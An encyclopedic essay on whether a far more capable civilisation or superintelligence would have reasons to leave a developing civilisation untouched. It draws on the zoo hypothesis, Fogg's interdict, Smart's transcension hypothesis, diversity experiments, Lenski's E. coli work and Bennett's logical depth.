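# Whether a far more capable civilisation would have reasons to leave others alone

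## The question and the distinctions it needs

Whether a far more capable civilisation would have reasons to leave a less capable one alone is a question in ethics and value theory that grew largely out of the search for extraterrestrial life. Suppose such a civilisation finds an inhabited planet thousands of years behind it. It could do nothing, or it could, with little effort, watch the planet unnoticed, cure its diseases, rewrite its politics, or run a copy of the whole world, inhabitants included, on its own computers.

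A *capable actor* is anything, whether a civilisation or a superintelligent machine, that could reshape a less capable civilisation with little sacrifice. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, a paper on looking for traces of alien technology, uses the word "entities" for a similar reason, since non-biological ones could be more common than the biological species that preceded them. The less capable party is the *developing civilisation*. *Restraint* means choosing not to intervene when one could. It allows *independent development*, which is development that no more capable outsider has caused or steered.

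People often leave others alone because helping takes too much effort or money, or because interfering is dangerous. Neither reason applies to a civilisation that could intervene easily and safely. Any remaining reason for it to hold back must come from what it would disturb or what it owes the people who live there.

### Forms of intervention

Intervention is any deliberate act that changes a developing civilisation's course. This includes both governing a planet and vaccinating its inhabitants, and two people who agree that a capable actor should not govern the planet may disagree about whether it should provide vaccines.

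Unseen observation does not count as intervention under this definition, because it changes nothing in the civilisation being observed. People might still resent it as spying. It becomes intervention once the observer lets itself be noticed or acts on what it has learned.

Contact that brings no help or orders may still affect a civilisation, simply by revealing that others exist. In *Planets are inhabited by living creatures* (1933), the Russian rocket theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky asked "What if this knowledge does harm?" and imagined massacres among a people not ready for it.

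A more capable civilisation could help another in several ways. The futurist Allen Tough tried to sort them by holding mock meetings, some alone with a tape recorder and some with students at the University of Toronto, in which everyone spoke as an advanced extraterrestrial. The meetings are not evidence about extraterrestrials, but they produced a useful range of positions. Tough's *What Role Will Extraterrestrials Play In Humanity's Future?* distinguishes emergency protection, such as jamming the launch codes at the start of a nuclear war, from slower work to reduce a civilisation's dangers and from help with its arts, philosophy or science. The slower work could be done with informed consent, by open force, or secretly, for example by disabling warheads or changing leaders' minds without their knowledge. Tough counts secret intervention as help, but it is hard to see how it differs from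 control, except that nobody can object because nobody knows it is happening.

Control proper means that the outsider sets the civilisation's rules or goals. Replacement is the most extreme case. Tsiolkovsky (1928), in *The Will of the Universe*, described higher beings who painlessly eliminate rudimentary life on other planets and settle their own offspring there. In his account they act out of kindness, because a planet populated this way skips the long misery of evolving.

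Finally, an actor can leave a civilisation alone and still take what surrounds it. Kuiper and Morris (1977), in *Searching for Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, argued that if ships can travel at a tenth of the speed of light, the galaxy is either essentially empty of technological civilisations or extensively colonised. In a colonised galaxy, an actor could send one planet no messages and impose no laws on it, yet occupy every star around it. After some centuries of spaceflight, the planet's inhabitants would find no unoccupied star nearby to settle.

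A reason against one of these acts may have no force against another. Someone who fears that a young culture will end up just like an older one has grounds to oppose contact and teaching, but hardly any to oppose deflecting an asteroid. A people's right to run its own affairs counts heavily against control and much less against an offer that it can refuse. Running the copy on the actor's computers leaves the original planet unchanged, so it is not an intervention there, though those who live inside the copy may have objections of their own. The copy matters here because an actor that can get what it wants from it has less need of the original.

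### The zoo hypothesis

The modern discussion began in 1950, when the physicist Enrico Fermi asked of extraterrestrials, "Where is everybody?" If technological civilisations are common, the galaxy is old enough for them to have reached Earth long ago, yet no one has found any sign of them. In *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), the radio astronomer John Ball proposed that intelligent life may be almost everywhere and has set humanity aside "as part of a wilderness area or zoo". He concluded that humans will never find these others, because they do not want to be found and have the technology to stay hidden (quoted in Nielsen, *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment*, 2015).

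Restraint is more like protecting a wilderness than running a zoo. Zookeepers feed, breed and fence in their animals, while the wardens of a wilderness mostly keep people out.

*Tsiolkovsky and extraterrestrial intelligence* (Finney, Lytkin and Finney, 2000) shows that Tsiolkovsky proposed before Ball that advanced beings were deliberately leaving humanity alone, in the hope that it might develop "a new and wonderful stream of life". This is hard to reconcile with the gardener of 1928, and the two pictures together cover most of the later disagreement.

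The zoo hypothesis conflates two questions, whether restraint explains the silence and whether there would be good reason for restraint. As an explanation, it has some problems. Crawford considers it the most plausible way to reconcile a galaxy full of technological civilisations with the lack of evidence for any, but doubts that many independent civilisations would all keep the same rule, and concludes that such civilisations are probably very rare. Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, likewise identifies a motive shared by all civilisations as the hypothesis's most basic assumption. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) places the celestial zoo among the "rather extreme explanations" and looks for more mundane ones.

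These doubts concern what happens in the galaxy and don't settle whether a far more capable civilisation would have reasons to leave others alone. If the galaxy is empty, nobody is exercising restraint towards Earth, but a human expedition or a machine that one day came upon a younger civilisation would still have to decide what to do. Restraint could also fully explain the silence yet rest on a poor reason, such as that the spectacle amuses a paying public. *Aliens on Earth. Are reports of close encounters correct?* (2012) draws this possibility from the word "zoo".

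A popular article from the SETI Institute mixes the two questions. It attributes two motives to Ball's extraterrestrials, respect for humanity's right to pursue its own destiny and a liking for diversity, and then objects that people on Earth interfere with one another's cultures all the time. That interference is fair evidence of how capable actors might behave, but little evidence of how they should behave.

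### Restraint, indifference, inability and fear

A planet that nobody visits looks the same to its inhabitants whatever keeps the visitors away. Ball's later scale of ten possible answers to Fermi's question, in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (a note revised in 2004), helps to separate the causes. At the fifth step, other civilisations know about humanity but ignore it, since it poses no threat and has nothing they want. The sixth and seventh steps are the zoo hypothesis proper. At the sixth, a few of their scientists study humanity discreetly, and at the seventh, the outsiders take more interest and study it in some detail, still unnoticed. At the eighth, they occasionally dabble in human affairs, and at the ninth, Earth is an experiment in their laboratory.

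The fifth step is indifference. A civilisation that leaves others alone because it never thinks of interfering shows no restraint, just as a walker shows none by passing an anthill without thinking of kicking it. Carl Sagan suggested something like this indifference in *On the Detectivity of Advanced Galactic Civilizations*, published in the same year as Ball's first paper, where he wrote that civilisations substantially ahead of ours would probably have "minimal interest" in communicating.

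Being unable to reach others is different from choosing to leave them alone. Kuiper and Morris write that one conclusion a failed search would permit is that others exist but for some unknown reason cannot spread between the stars. *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* (2011) distinguishes deliberate concealment from the possibility of a simple failure to notice, in which alien probes are in the asteroid belt but humans have overlooked them because space is so large.

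Fear is the easiest of these to mistake for restraint, because a fearful civilisation also hides on purpose. Under the "dark forest" hypothesis, named after a 2008 novel by Liu Cixin, civilisations keep silent so that no stronger, hostile neighbour will find and destroy them. Ball reasons that if others are hiding from us they must care about us, "else why bother to hide?" But they could also hide out of fear, without any concern for anyone else's development.

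One way to tell these cases apart is to ask what each actor would do if circumstances changed. The incapable actor may intervene once it has a faster ship, the frightened actor once its enemies are gone, and the indifferent actor once it finds something useful on the planet. A restrained actor already has the means, the safety and some interest in acting, but holds back anyway. Real cases could be mixed. Ball prefers the sixth step, on which a handful of specialists study Earth and the rest of their society has never heard of it, much as the biologist E. O. Wilson knew and cared about a species of army ant and Bill Clinton did not. In such a society, only the specialists would need a reason to hold back.

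### Instrumental, final and intrinsic value

Many reasons for restraint appeal to something valuable that intervention would damage. How strong they are depends on the kind of value.

A bus ticket has *instrumental value* because it is worth having for the journey, and any other ticket for the same journey would do. A thing has *final value* if it is valuable for its own sake, and this may depend on its history or its relations to other things. Many people value an original painting this way and would not exchange it for a flawless copy, because the painter never touched the copy. *Intrinsic value* is final value that depends only on what a thing is in itself. The pleasure of a hot bath is a fair example, since it seems good because of how it feels, wherever the water came from.

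Philosophers long treated final and intrinsic value as one thing, and many still use "intrinsic" for both. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that this confuses the distinction between ends and means with the distinction between unconditional goodness and goodness that depends on something else. As a result, anything that owes its goodness to something outside itself is treated as a mere means. *A Distinction in Value* (1999) credits Korsgaard, Shelly Kagan and John O'Neill with attacking the traditional view, which goes back to G. E. Moore, and arguing that some final values are not intrinsic.

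The distinction between final and intrinsic value matters for wilderness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* mentions that some people find intrinsic value in wildernesses "untouched by human hand". But being untouched is a fact about a forest's past, and a replanted forest could match an untouched one tree for tree without sharing that past. In the narrower sense of "intrinsic", then, the value of being untouched is final but not intrinsic.

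If an untouched civilisation's value is instrumental, anything that does the same job can replace it. If its value is purely intrinsic, a capable actor could swap it for an exact duplicate without losing any of that value, though the swap might wrong the people it removed. Considering value alone, the actor has a reason to prefer the original to a perfect duplicate only if the original has final value that depends on its history or relations.

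### The central argument

The best-known case for restraint starts from variety. Variety, or diversity, is a matter of how many kinds of thing there are, how evenly spread they are and how much they differ. The argument has four premises:

1. Untouched civilisations produce variety.
2. Capable actors have reason to want variety.
3. Intervention reduces that variety.
4. Nothing else supplies it as well.

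So capable actors have a reason for restraint, but the chance to end a plague in an afternoon might outweigh it.

The first premise is a factual claim that is hard to check because we know of only one civilisation. The second can be read in two ways. Tsiolkovsky's advanced beings, as Finney and colleagues quote him, hope that newcomers will "renew and supplement" their own perfected life, which makes the variety instrumentally valuable to them. Others might hold that a more varied universe is better even if nobody uses the variety.

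Whether premise 3 is plausible depends on the form of intervention. It is plausible for teaching and for control. Tough thinks intervention is inappropriate in any sphere where a young civilisation shows promise of producing something unlike anything else in the galaxy, but he would let outsiders point out dead ends to encourage diversity. Emergency protection is an even harder case for the premise, because a civilisation that has killed itself in a nuclear war will produce no further variety. At most, the argument supports restraint about some acts, and an actor might even have to intervene to preserve variety.

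Premise 4 attracts the most dispute. An actor that can run one copy of a planet can presumably run a million, each with a different starting point, and can perhaps invent unfamiliar cultures. The *substitution objection* is that if these can provide whatever untouched civilisations provide, the actor has no need to leave any civilisation untouched. The objection applies even if variety is valued for its own sake, because manufactured variety is still variety, unless it matters where the variety came from.

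Other reasons for restraint do not depend on premise 4. The ability to create another people does not weaken an existing people's claim to govern itself. A civilisation may also have value as the product of its own history, or sentimental value for an actor with some tie to it, and a replacement would not preserve either. Other reasons concern the good of the developing civilisation itself. In 1928 Tsiolkovsky asked whether outsiders should have stopped the war of 1914. He granted that this would have spared many people suffering and death, but answered that only such suffering could have taught humanity an aversion to war. The outbreak of another world war eleven years later showed that the lesson had not held. But whether or not his reasoning was good, it does not rely on a premise about variety, so the ability to make other worlds would not answer it.

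## The argument that untouched civilisations are a source of new ideas

A civilisation that can build almost anything has little reason to take metal or water from an inhabited planet. It might still want the inhabitants' knowledge or future ideas. In the instrumental version of the argument from variety, this is why it would leave them alone, since contact would make their ideas more like its own.

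### Knowledge as the scarce good

Martyn Fogg, a British writer on planetary engineering, made an early version of this argument in his 1987 "interdict hypothesis". Fogg simulated the spread of the first technological civilisations and concluded that they could have filled the galaxy long before humans appeared. Under the hypothesis, expansion ends when no free territory is left, and the civilisations settle into a steady state in which they value knowledge more than land. They agree to stay away from inhabited planets because they value them more as sources of information than as places to live.

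In *If the Universe Is Teeming with Aliens . . . Where Is Everybody?*, Webb presents the interdict as an expanded zoo hypothesis that tries to repair some of the original's weaknesses. One weakness Webb lists is that the zoo hypothesis does not explain why nobody settled Earth before complex life appeared. Ethically advanced visitors might leave intelligent beings alone but not single-celled organisms. An interest in future knowledge gives them a reason to leave those cells alone too, since an unfamiliar civilisation might one day descend from them.

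*The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (Forgan 2016) describes the ban on contact in Fogg's scheme as serving both sides, so the scheme reflects some concern for a planet's inhabitants as well as interest in what they know. Interest in knowledge alone would justify fewer reserves than Fogg needs. Observers will probably learn less from the ten-thousandth inhabited planet than from the tenth, but its land and energy will be just as valuable. A civilisation that cared only about information might keep a few hundred planets untouched and settle the rest.

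One reason to expect capable civilisations to want knowledge is the "Intelligence Principle", which the historian of astronomy Steven Dick proposed in 2003. It holds that the drive to preserve and improve knowledge and intelligence is the central force in cultural evolution, so a society that can raise its intelligence will do so. Dick used the principle to argue that long-lived civilisations have probably exchanged their biological bodies for machines. The principle only weakly supports restraint, because it does not specify where the knowledge should come from. A civilisation that followed it might leave a younger one alone for the sake of its ideas, or might dismantle the younger one's planet to build a larger computer.

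Lane's *Self-Preservation and Information* gives a reason to look for knowledge on other civilisations' planets. Hauling goods between stars takes more resources than making them at home, but information compresses well and is easy to send, so it is the one resource worth collecting from far away. A collector could never be sure it had enough, because its physics might not be final and any information it left behind might be needed to solve a later problem.

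Lane borrows the astrobiologist Nathalie Cabrol's principle that life and its environment evolve together, which makes each planet a unique experiment. George de Mestral invented Velcro after burdock seeds clung to his socks and coat, and on a planet without hooked seeds perhaps nobody would have thought of it. A civilisation that grows living tissue to do the work of machines might find many human mechanical inventions new. Art, music and literature do not seem to progress from less to more advanced, so a backward planet could supply as much of them as any other. Old societies also tend to cling to false beliefs, and Lane thinks exposure to a wholly different outlook would loosen these more than anything else. The supply of new ideas would also last. Jane Goodall's study of chimpanzees took sixty years, and a study of two thousand years might seem brief to a very long-lived observer.

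Lane argues that such an observer would have to stay hidden, because a civilisation that learned of it might change course, making its information less unique and less valuable. This is the simplest form of the argument for restraint, and Lane's version shows that it offers little protection. Lane's extraterrestrials also hide for their own safety, and they keep watch in case the planet becomes dangerous. Once it advances too far, the risk outweighs the value of the information and "the threat would be terminated". Much of what interests them about a planet also does not come from its civilisation. Lane suggests that Earth's living things may contain as much information as all of human thought. An actor interested in the burdock's hooked seeds, for example, would need to protect only the plant.

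### Smart's argument against one-way messages

The futurist John Smart put the loss of variety through contact at the centre of an argument in *The transcension hypothesis* (2012). Smart borrows from biology a distinction between evolution, which is creative and hard to predict, and development, which brings organisms of one kind to much the same form, as it does with identical twins. Civilisations, on this view, undergo both. The argument about messages has five steps:

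1. All sufficiently advanced civilisations retreat into ever smaller and denser environments, and in the end into something like a black hole. Smart calls this transcension and puts it forward as a hypothesis.
2. There they merge, and some form of selection takes place. Smart introduces this with an "if".
3. Neighbouring civilisations are so far apart, and transcend so quickly, that they can hardly hold a conversation beforehand. This is another "if". It leaves one-way messages and probes as the only real way to communicate.
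4. One-way messages make the civilisations that receive them more alike, so that they reach transcension with fewer differences between them. Smart writes that messages "may provably" do this.
5. Higher intelligences tend to maximise their local diversity, and also to merge and advance intelligence in the universe as a whole. This is a further "if".

Smart concludes that an ethical rule against one-way messages and probes might emerge in all sufficiently advanced civilisations. Every step in the argument is conditional or hedged, and the conclusion is only as probable as all the steps being true together. Smart's phrase "may provably" is odd, because a proof would need a model of how a message changes the people who receive it, and the result would depend on that model.

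In a later essay for the blog Centauri Dreams, Smart wrote that each civilisation's science, experience and wisdom is unique to its place and incomplete. In his view, the purpose of the merger is to let civilisations compare what they have when they finally meet, and perhaps make something more complex out of it.

The transcension hypothesis predicts that radio leakage should stop without exception as each civilisation matures, and that planets with signs of life should be scarcer in the inner part of the galaxy's habitable zone, where the older civilisations arose. These predictions bear on step 1, and astronomers could confirm both without learning how a message affects those who receive it.

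The case for restraint needs only step 4 of this argument, broadened to cover conversation and teaching as well as broadcasts. Step 3 does not apply to a capable actor already within reach of a planet, because it could hold a conversation with the inhabitants. The black holes matter only as the place where scattered knowledge comes together, and an observer could gather that knowledge just as well by quietly recording what each civilisation produced.

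### What similarity costs

Statisticians have a measure of how much information is lost when sources resemble one another. Suppose that *n* civilisations each estimate the same unknown quantity, with errors of the same typical size. Let *r* be the average correlation between the errors of any two of them. It is 0 if one civilisation's error gives no clue to another's, and 1 if they always err together. Averaging *n* independent estimates divides the variance of the error by *n*. Averaging correlated estimates helps less, because errors that everyone shares do not cancel out, and the variance falls only to (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of its original size. The group is therefore as informative as a smaller number of independent civilisations, its effective sample size:

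*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For 100 civilisations this gives 100 when *r* is 0, about 9 when *r* is 0.1, and about 2 when *r* is 0.5. Adding more civilisations of the same kind barely helps, since the figure can never exceed 1/*r*. With a correlation of 0.1, even a million civilisations are worth no more than ten independent ones. But a single newcomer whose errors are independent of the others' can make a large difference. Adding one to 100 civilisations with a correlation of 0.5 raises the total from about 2 to about 3. A young planet could therefore be valuable to a galaxy of older civilisations that have long been in contact with one another.

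These figures are only an illustration. Nobody knows what *r* is for civilisations, and averaging estimates is not much like having ideas. An actor in search of ideas may care about the best one and ignore the rest. Suppose that each civilisation's best idea gets a score, and that the scores follow a bell curve. The expected top score then falls much more slowly as the correlation rises:

| Average correlation among 100 civilisations | Independent civilisations that would give an equally accurate average | Independent civilisations that would give an equally good best idea |
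|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | about 9 | about 70 |
| 0.5 | about 2 | about 16 |

How much the actor would lose by making contact therefore depends on its goals. Contact might also raise every score, though mostly because the actor would be passing on ideas it already has.

### What shared information does to groups of people

No one can run the experiment on planets, but social scientists have run small versions of it on people. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues in Zurich asked 144 students to estimate quantities such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. The students worked in groups of twelve, estimated each of six quantities five times, and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, some saw no one else's answers, some saw the group's average and some saw every answer. The estimates of students who saw the average or the individual answers converged, and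 these students grew more confident, but their collective estimate did not improve. The correct answer was also more likely to lie near the edge of their narrower range of estimates.

The psychologist Simon Farrell reanalysed the data, which look like good evidence for Smart's fourth step, and found that the individual students had, on the whole, become more accurate. Sharing opinions therefore helped the students, although it was bad for anyone who wanted to draw on the full spread of those opinions. Contact could likewise benefit a developing civilisation while leaving the capable actor worse off.

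The effect of sharing ideas also depends on who has the most influence. Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola published a similar study in 2017 with 1,360 participants. Exchanging estimates made the group's average more accurate when everyone had equal influence, but when one person was at the centre of the network, the group drifted towards that person's estimate, whether it was good or bad. A far more capable civilisation that made itself known would almost certainly hold that central position.

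Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts studied taste instead of estimates. In a 2006 paper they described a website where 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The website randomly assigned the others to eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. The worlds started out identical and drew on the same public, yet different songs became popular in each. One song, "Lockdown", ranked first in one world and fortieth in another. Songs that were popular among visitors who saw no download counts seldom did badly in any world, and unpopular ones seldom did well, but the songs in between could end up at almost any rank.

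If all these visitors had shared one world, there would have been one chart instead of eight, so separation clearly preserved differences. It is less clear that those differences were valuable. Nobody in the experiment wrote a song, and the charts diverged largely because of who happened to come first. An actor that studied all eight would have learned something about fashion, but much of the variation among them was randomness, which it could have generated itself.

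An experiment by Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd, published in 2016, comes closer to invention. Players in a computer task combined ingredients to improve a remedy, and they could copy what had worked for others. Remedies could be improved along two lines, and the best ones combined products of both. In fully connected groups, people copied whoever was ahead, so the group tended to follow one line and drop the other. Partly connected groups of the same size kept more solutions in use, and some found complex remedies that no fully connected group did. However, Derex and Boyd designed the task so that the best solutions needed both lines, and it is unclear how often real discoveries have that structure.

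Contact would probably lead a civilisation to abandon some good ideas too early. The philosopher Kevin Zollman gives the example of stomach ulcers. A 1954 study looked for bacteria in the stomachs of more than a thousand patients and found none, and most researchers then dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s, and they were right. If fewer people had heard about the negative result, someone might have kept working on the idea.

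Zollman modelled this in a 2010 paper on what he called transient diversity. Simulated scientists choose repeatedly between two methods, one slightly better than the other, and revise their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. When everyone hears from everyone, the community agrees sooner but is more likely to give up the better method for good after an unlucky run of early results. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found in 2017 that limited communication helps only in a small range of cases, mainly where the methods are nearly equal and the scientists have little data. On easier questions, hearing from everyone does no harm and lets the community agree sooner.

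### Permanent isolation or late contact

None of this research supports permanent isolation. Derex and Boyd's players had to exchange results at some point to combine the two lines. Zollman called the useful kind of diversity transient because it has to end. When the simulated scientists were both poorly connected and very stubborn, the community often failed to settle on the better method. Small isolated populations may also have trouble sustaining complicated technology, though a planet of billions is in much less danger of this. In 2010, Michelle Kline and Boyd compared ten island societies in Oceania and found that those with smaller populations had fewer and simpler fishing tools.

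So for the participants, the best arrangement seems to be a long separation followed by exchange. A capable actor, however, can watch without taking part. It can combine what it learns from a thousand planets without passing any of it on, so its work does not make the civilisations more alike. For the actor's own purposes, permanent isolation under permanent observation may be better than contact at any date. The civilisations would get nothing out of this arrangement, and they could reasonably complain that the actor was using them.

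An observer can copy a planet's symphonies and theorems just by watching. But it cannot get a fresh judgement from the planet's thinkers on the observer's own unsolved problems without telling them what the problems are. This is a reason for some contact. Because each question reveals something about the questioner, the contact should preferably come late and be confined to a few narrow questions.

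Late contact is a long-standing version of the zoo hypothesis. Centauri Dreams' *Can the 'Zoo Hypothesis' Be Saved?* (2024) cites David Brin's 1983 paper on the silence of the galaxy, in which he considered observers who wait until a species is mature enough to join a galactic club. Waiting gives the species time to form its own sciences and arts. Once it joins, it will have fewer ideas that nobody in the club has influenced, so an actor that wanted only new ideas would delay the invitation until the species had begun to produce fewer of them.

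Contact could even stop a civilisation from producing new ideas. An interview on Centauri Dreams includes the question of whether people would still try to discover anything if an "Encyclopedia Galactica" arrived from civilisations a billion years old, with solutions to the greatest problems of philosophy, mathematics and the sciences. If many people gave up, the planet's ideas would be fewer as well as more familiar. Alternatively, researchers might skip the solved problems and reach new ones sooner. No experiment on students comes close to settling which would happen.

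### Whether separate histories turn out differently

If civilisations would resemble one another anyway, keeping them apart preserves very little. The correlation in the formula may come from contact, or equally from similar planets, bodies and problems. In 1989 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying the tape of life and predicted that the result would look quite different. Biologists have since tried something like this on a small scale.

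In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from one ancestral strain and kept them in identical flasks with a little glucose. They adapted in broadly similar ways, growing faster and producing larger cells. The liquid also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot eat when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one population began to eat it. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski wanted to know whether this was a rare accident that could have happened in any flask at any time. Lenski's laboratory had frozen samples every 500 generations, so they could restart the population from many points in its past. Citrate eaters evolved again in a few of these replays, but only in those started from generation 20,000 or later. In their 2008 paper they concluded that some earlier change in that population had made it possible to evolve citrate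 eating.

Someone watching one flask picked at random would have had a one in twelve chance of seeing this. Keeping the flasks separate may also have mattered, because if Lenski had regularly mixed them, the fastest-growing strain of the moment might have crowded out the lineage that was on its way to eating citrate. A group that copies its leader can drop a promising line of work in the same way.

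The result is less striking than it looks. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues grew *E. coli* under conditions that strongly favoured citrate eaters, and got them in as few as twelve generations. The rare innovation became almost routine when the benefit was large enough. The same could be true of civilisations. They will probably all make the discoveries that every society badly needs, and differ in things that none of them needs very much.

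Human history fits this fairly well. People invented writing independently at least three times, in Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica, and took up farming independently in about a dozen regions after the last ice age. When the Spanish arrived in the Americas, the societies there had been separate from those of Europe for well over ten thousand years, yet they too had cities, kings, taxes, temples and markets, which the Spanish recognised at once. Other things were new to the Spanish, such as the knotted cords on which the Inca state kept its records, and potatoes and maize, which went on to feed a large part of the world.

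But the people on both sides of the Atlantic belonged to one species, with the same brains and capacity for language, and lived through the same change of climate. Their similarity is weak evidence about beings that share no ancestor with humans, who would presumably differ more from one another.

Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist at Cambridge, thinks untouched civilisations might not differ so much. In *Life's Solution* (2003), he collected cases in which evolution reached the same solution more than once, such as the camera-like eyes of octopuses and vertebrates, and argued that something like human intelligence is close to inevitable on a suitable planet. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver replied that this view of evolution is biased, because people choose a feature of their own species and then notice a trend towards it in their own ancestry. Elephants who studied the history of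 noses could similarly conclude that evolution tends towards trunks. Lineweaver proposed looking at land isolated for tens of millions of years, such as Australia, Madagascar and South America. Each was an independent trial, and none produced a species with human-like intelligence. In his view, dolphins are not a separate case, because they inherited the beginnings of their large brains from ancestors they share with humans.

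Lineweaver's objection to the argument for inevitability is a good one, although a few continents are a small sample and tens of millions of years may be too short a trial. If he is right, technological civilisations are rare but each is likely to be unlike the others, whereas if Conway Morris is right, suitable planets will produce similar minds and an observer would learn less from each civilisation. By the earlier formula, an observer learns about as much from two fully independent civilisations as from a hundred with a correlation of 0.5. An actor that had found only one other civilisation in its galaxy would therefore have more reason to leave it undisturbed than one that had found thousands of similar civilisations.

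Species that independently evolved similar bodies and brains would not necessarily think alike, and how far their ideas converge probably depends on the subject. In mathematics and physics, independent thinkers tend to agree because there is a right answer to find, and a far more capable civilisation has probably already found most of what a younger one will discover. Music, law and religion have no single answer of that kind. Vinn (2026), in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?*, doubts that intelligence must lead to technology. An intellect that already had immortality, flawless memory and perfect communion with other minds would not need a technological civilisation. Such minds are hypothetical, but if anything like them exists, intelligent life does not always develop towards the same end, and the first step of Smart's argument is wrong.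 That would strengthen the case for restraint, since contact could erase more differences.

Even if civilisations converged completely, the actor would still have one use for untouched ones. Lane points out that each supplies data on how societies change, which would help an observer predict what other societies will do. To learn that civilisations converge on their own, the actor needs some that nobody has steered, because agreement among planets it had taught would not show this. But this is only a reason to leave a sample alone, perhaps a few dozen planets. Once those had all converged, the actor would have little to learn from the next one and would need some other reason to spare it, such as a belief that variety is good in itself.

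## Whether a superintelligence could produce the same variety itself

An actor has reason to keep even a few dozen planets untouched only if it cannot get what they provide more easily at home. A superintelligence might produce much of this itself by designing cultures, breeding artificial organisms until some of them formed societies, or simulating whole worlds and rerunning the interesting ones. A real planet has a single history, which unfolds at its own pace and cannot be rerun.

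In its strongest form, the substitution objection would give an actor that wanted as much variety as possible a reason to dismantle an inhabited planet. The actor could use the planet's matter and sunlight to build and power computers, which might run a million civilisations in place of one.

How far the objection succeeds depends on whether the actor is trying to replace randomness, variety, organised complexity or information about the actual world. People often confuse these, but some take almost no resources to produce and others may be impossible to manufacture.

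### Randomness and organised complexity

Randomness takes almost no effort to obtain. The IBM physicist Charles Bennett (2013), in *Computation and Civilization*, estimated that each square metre of the Earth's surface gives off about 10^30 bits of entropy a year as heat, where one bit is as much uncertainty as a coin toss. At that time, people worldwide were recording about 10^21 bits of digital data a year. An actor that wants unpredictability can point a sensor at a warm rock, so it doesn't need a civilisation for this. People are also a poor source of randomness, because when they make up a series of coin tosses, they include too few long runs of heads or tails.

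Variety is also easy to produce if it is the only goal. An actor could fill a billion flags with random coloured dots, and no two would be alike, but nobody would want to look at more than a few. Anyone who values the variety of civilisations presumably wants things that are organised as well as different, as languages and legal systems are.

Organisation is harder to define. *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given string of symbols, cannot measure it, because random noise scores highest. A million 1s have very low Kolmogorov complexity, because "print 1 a million times" is a complete description. The results of a million coin tosses have very high complexity, because there is almost certainly no shorter description than the full list.

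Bennett's alternative, *logical depth*, is roughly the time a computer needs to produce an object from its shortest description. A million 1s are shallow because their short program finishes almost at once. A million coin tosses are also shallow because their program only has to read out a list. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) gives the digits of pi as a contrast, since a short program can print them but has to do real calculation first. A genome has a fairly long description and probably also takes an enormous amount of work to produce. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) quotes Bennett's thesis that the most probable explanation of such a sequence is "an extremely long evolutionary process".

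| String | Length of its shortest program | Work that program has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A million 1s | Very short | Almost none |
| A million coin tosses | About as long as the string | Almost none |
| The first million digits of pi | Very short | Some |
| A genome | Long | Probably a vast amount |

The exact definition allows for programs slightly longer than the shortest. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett calls an object *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than *d* steps is at least *s* bits longer than it needs to be. Each unnecessary bit halves the chance of generating that program by tossing coins, so any quick explanation of a deep object is far-fetched.

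Under what Bennett calls a slow growth law, a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. A flask of sterile broth will not suddenly become a bacterial culture, although the second law of thermodynamics would allow it. Someone has to add a bacterium, which carries the results of billions of years of evolution. Likewise, a superintelligence that wants something as organised as a genome must either do the computation itself or find a place, such as an inhabited planet, where it has already happened.

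Depth measures computing steps wherever they take place, so it gives no special reason to value natural civilisations. Bennett imagines replacing every accident in the Earth's history with numbers from a simple pseudorandom formula. A short program could generate all the resulting plants and animals, so their Kolmogorov complexity would be very low, but they would be about as deep as the real ones. A sufficiently detailed simulation could therefore supply organised complexity too, though the slow growth law sets a minimum number of computing steps for producing it.

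No general method can compute logical depth, and *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) objects that some highly organised objects may have low depth, because their organisation lies in a long description that unfolds quickly. Depth is also a doubtful guide to what is worth having. In the 2013 talk, Bennett considered treating complexity as a measure of good, so that a good deed builds something that would be hard to replace, but he noted that a nuclear weapon is complex too. How hard a thing is to replace also depends on who has to replace it, and a superintelligence might quickly replace much that people could not.

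A genome also contains information about a real environment, which depth does not measure. Cerf, a physicist then at the California Institute of Technology, helped develop a measure of complexity based on this idea. It counts the information that a string shares with its surroundings, which is almost zero for random strings. A polar bear's genome reflects facts about ice, cold and seals. The genome of an animal from an invented ice world could be just as deep, but it would reflect facts about that invented world.

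### Designed variety and the evidence from current AI

Random noise fed into a computer could in principle produce anything, including a culture, though noise alone will not produce one. Bennett describes a monkey that types 0s and 1s into a computer at random, and so has some chance of entering any given program. The chance of typing a particular 100-bit program is about one in 10^30. A computer making 10^42 attempts a second would find that program almost instantly, but would need about 50 billion years to find a 200-bit program, the length of 25 typed characters. A superintelligence would therefore need a way to steer the search.

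One way a superintelligence could produce the variety is to design it, by working out many possible societies, using randomness to choose among the options, and discarding any that were too similar. Human authors do this on a small scale, and they tend to borrow. J. R. R. Tolkien invented several languages with their own grammars and histories, but one of them sounds a good deal like Finnish and another like Welsh. A superintelligence would know far more languages than Tolkien did, but it would still be combining and extending what it knew.

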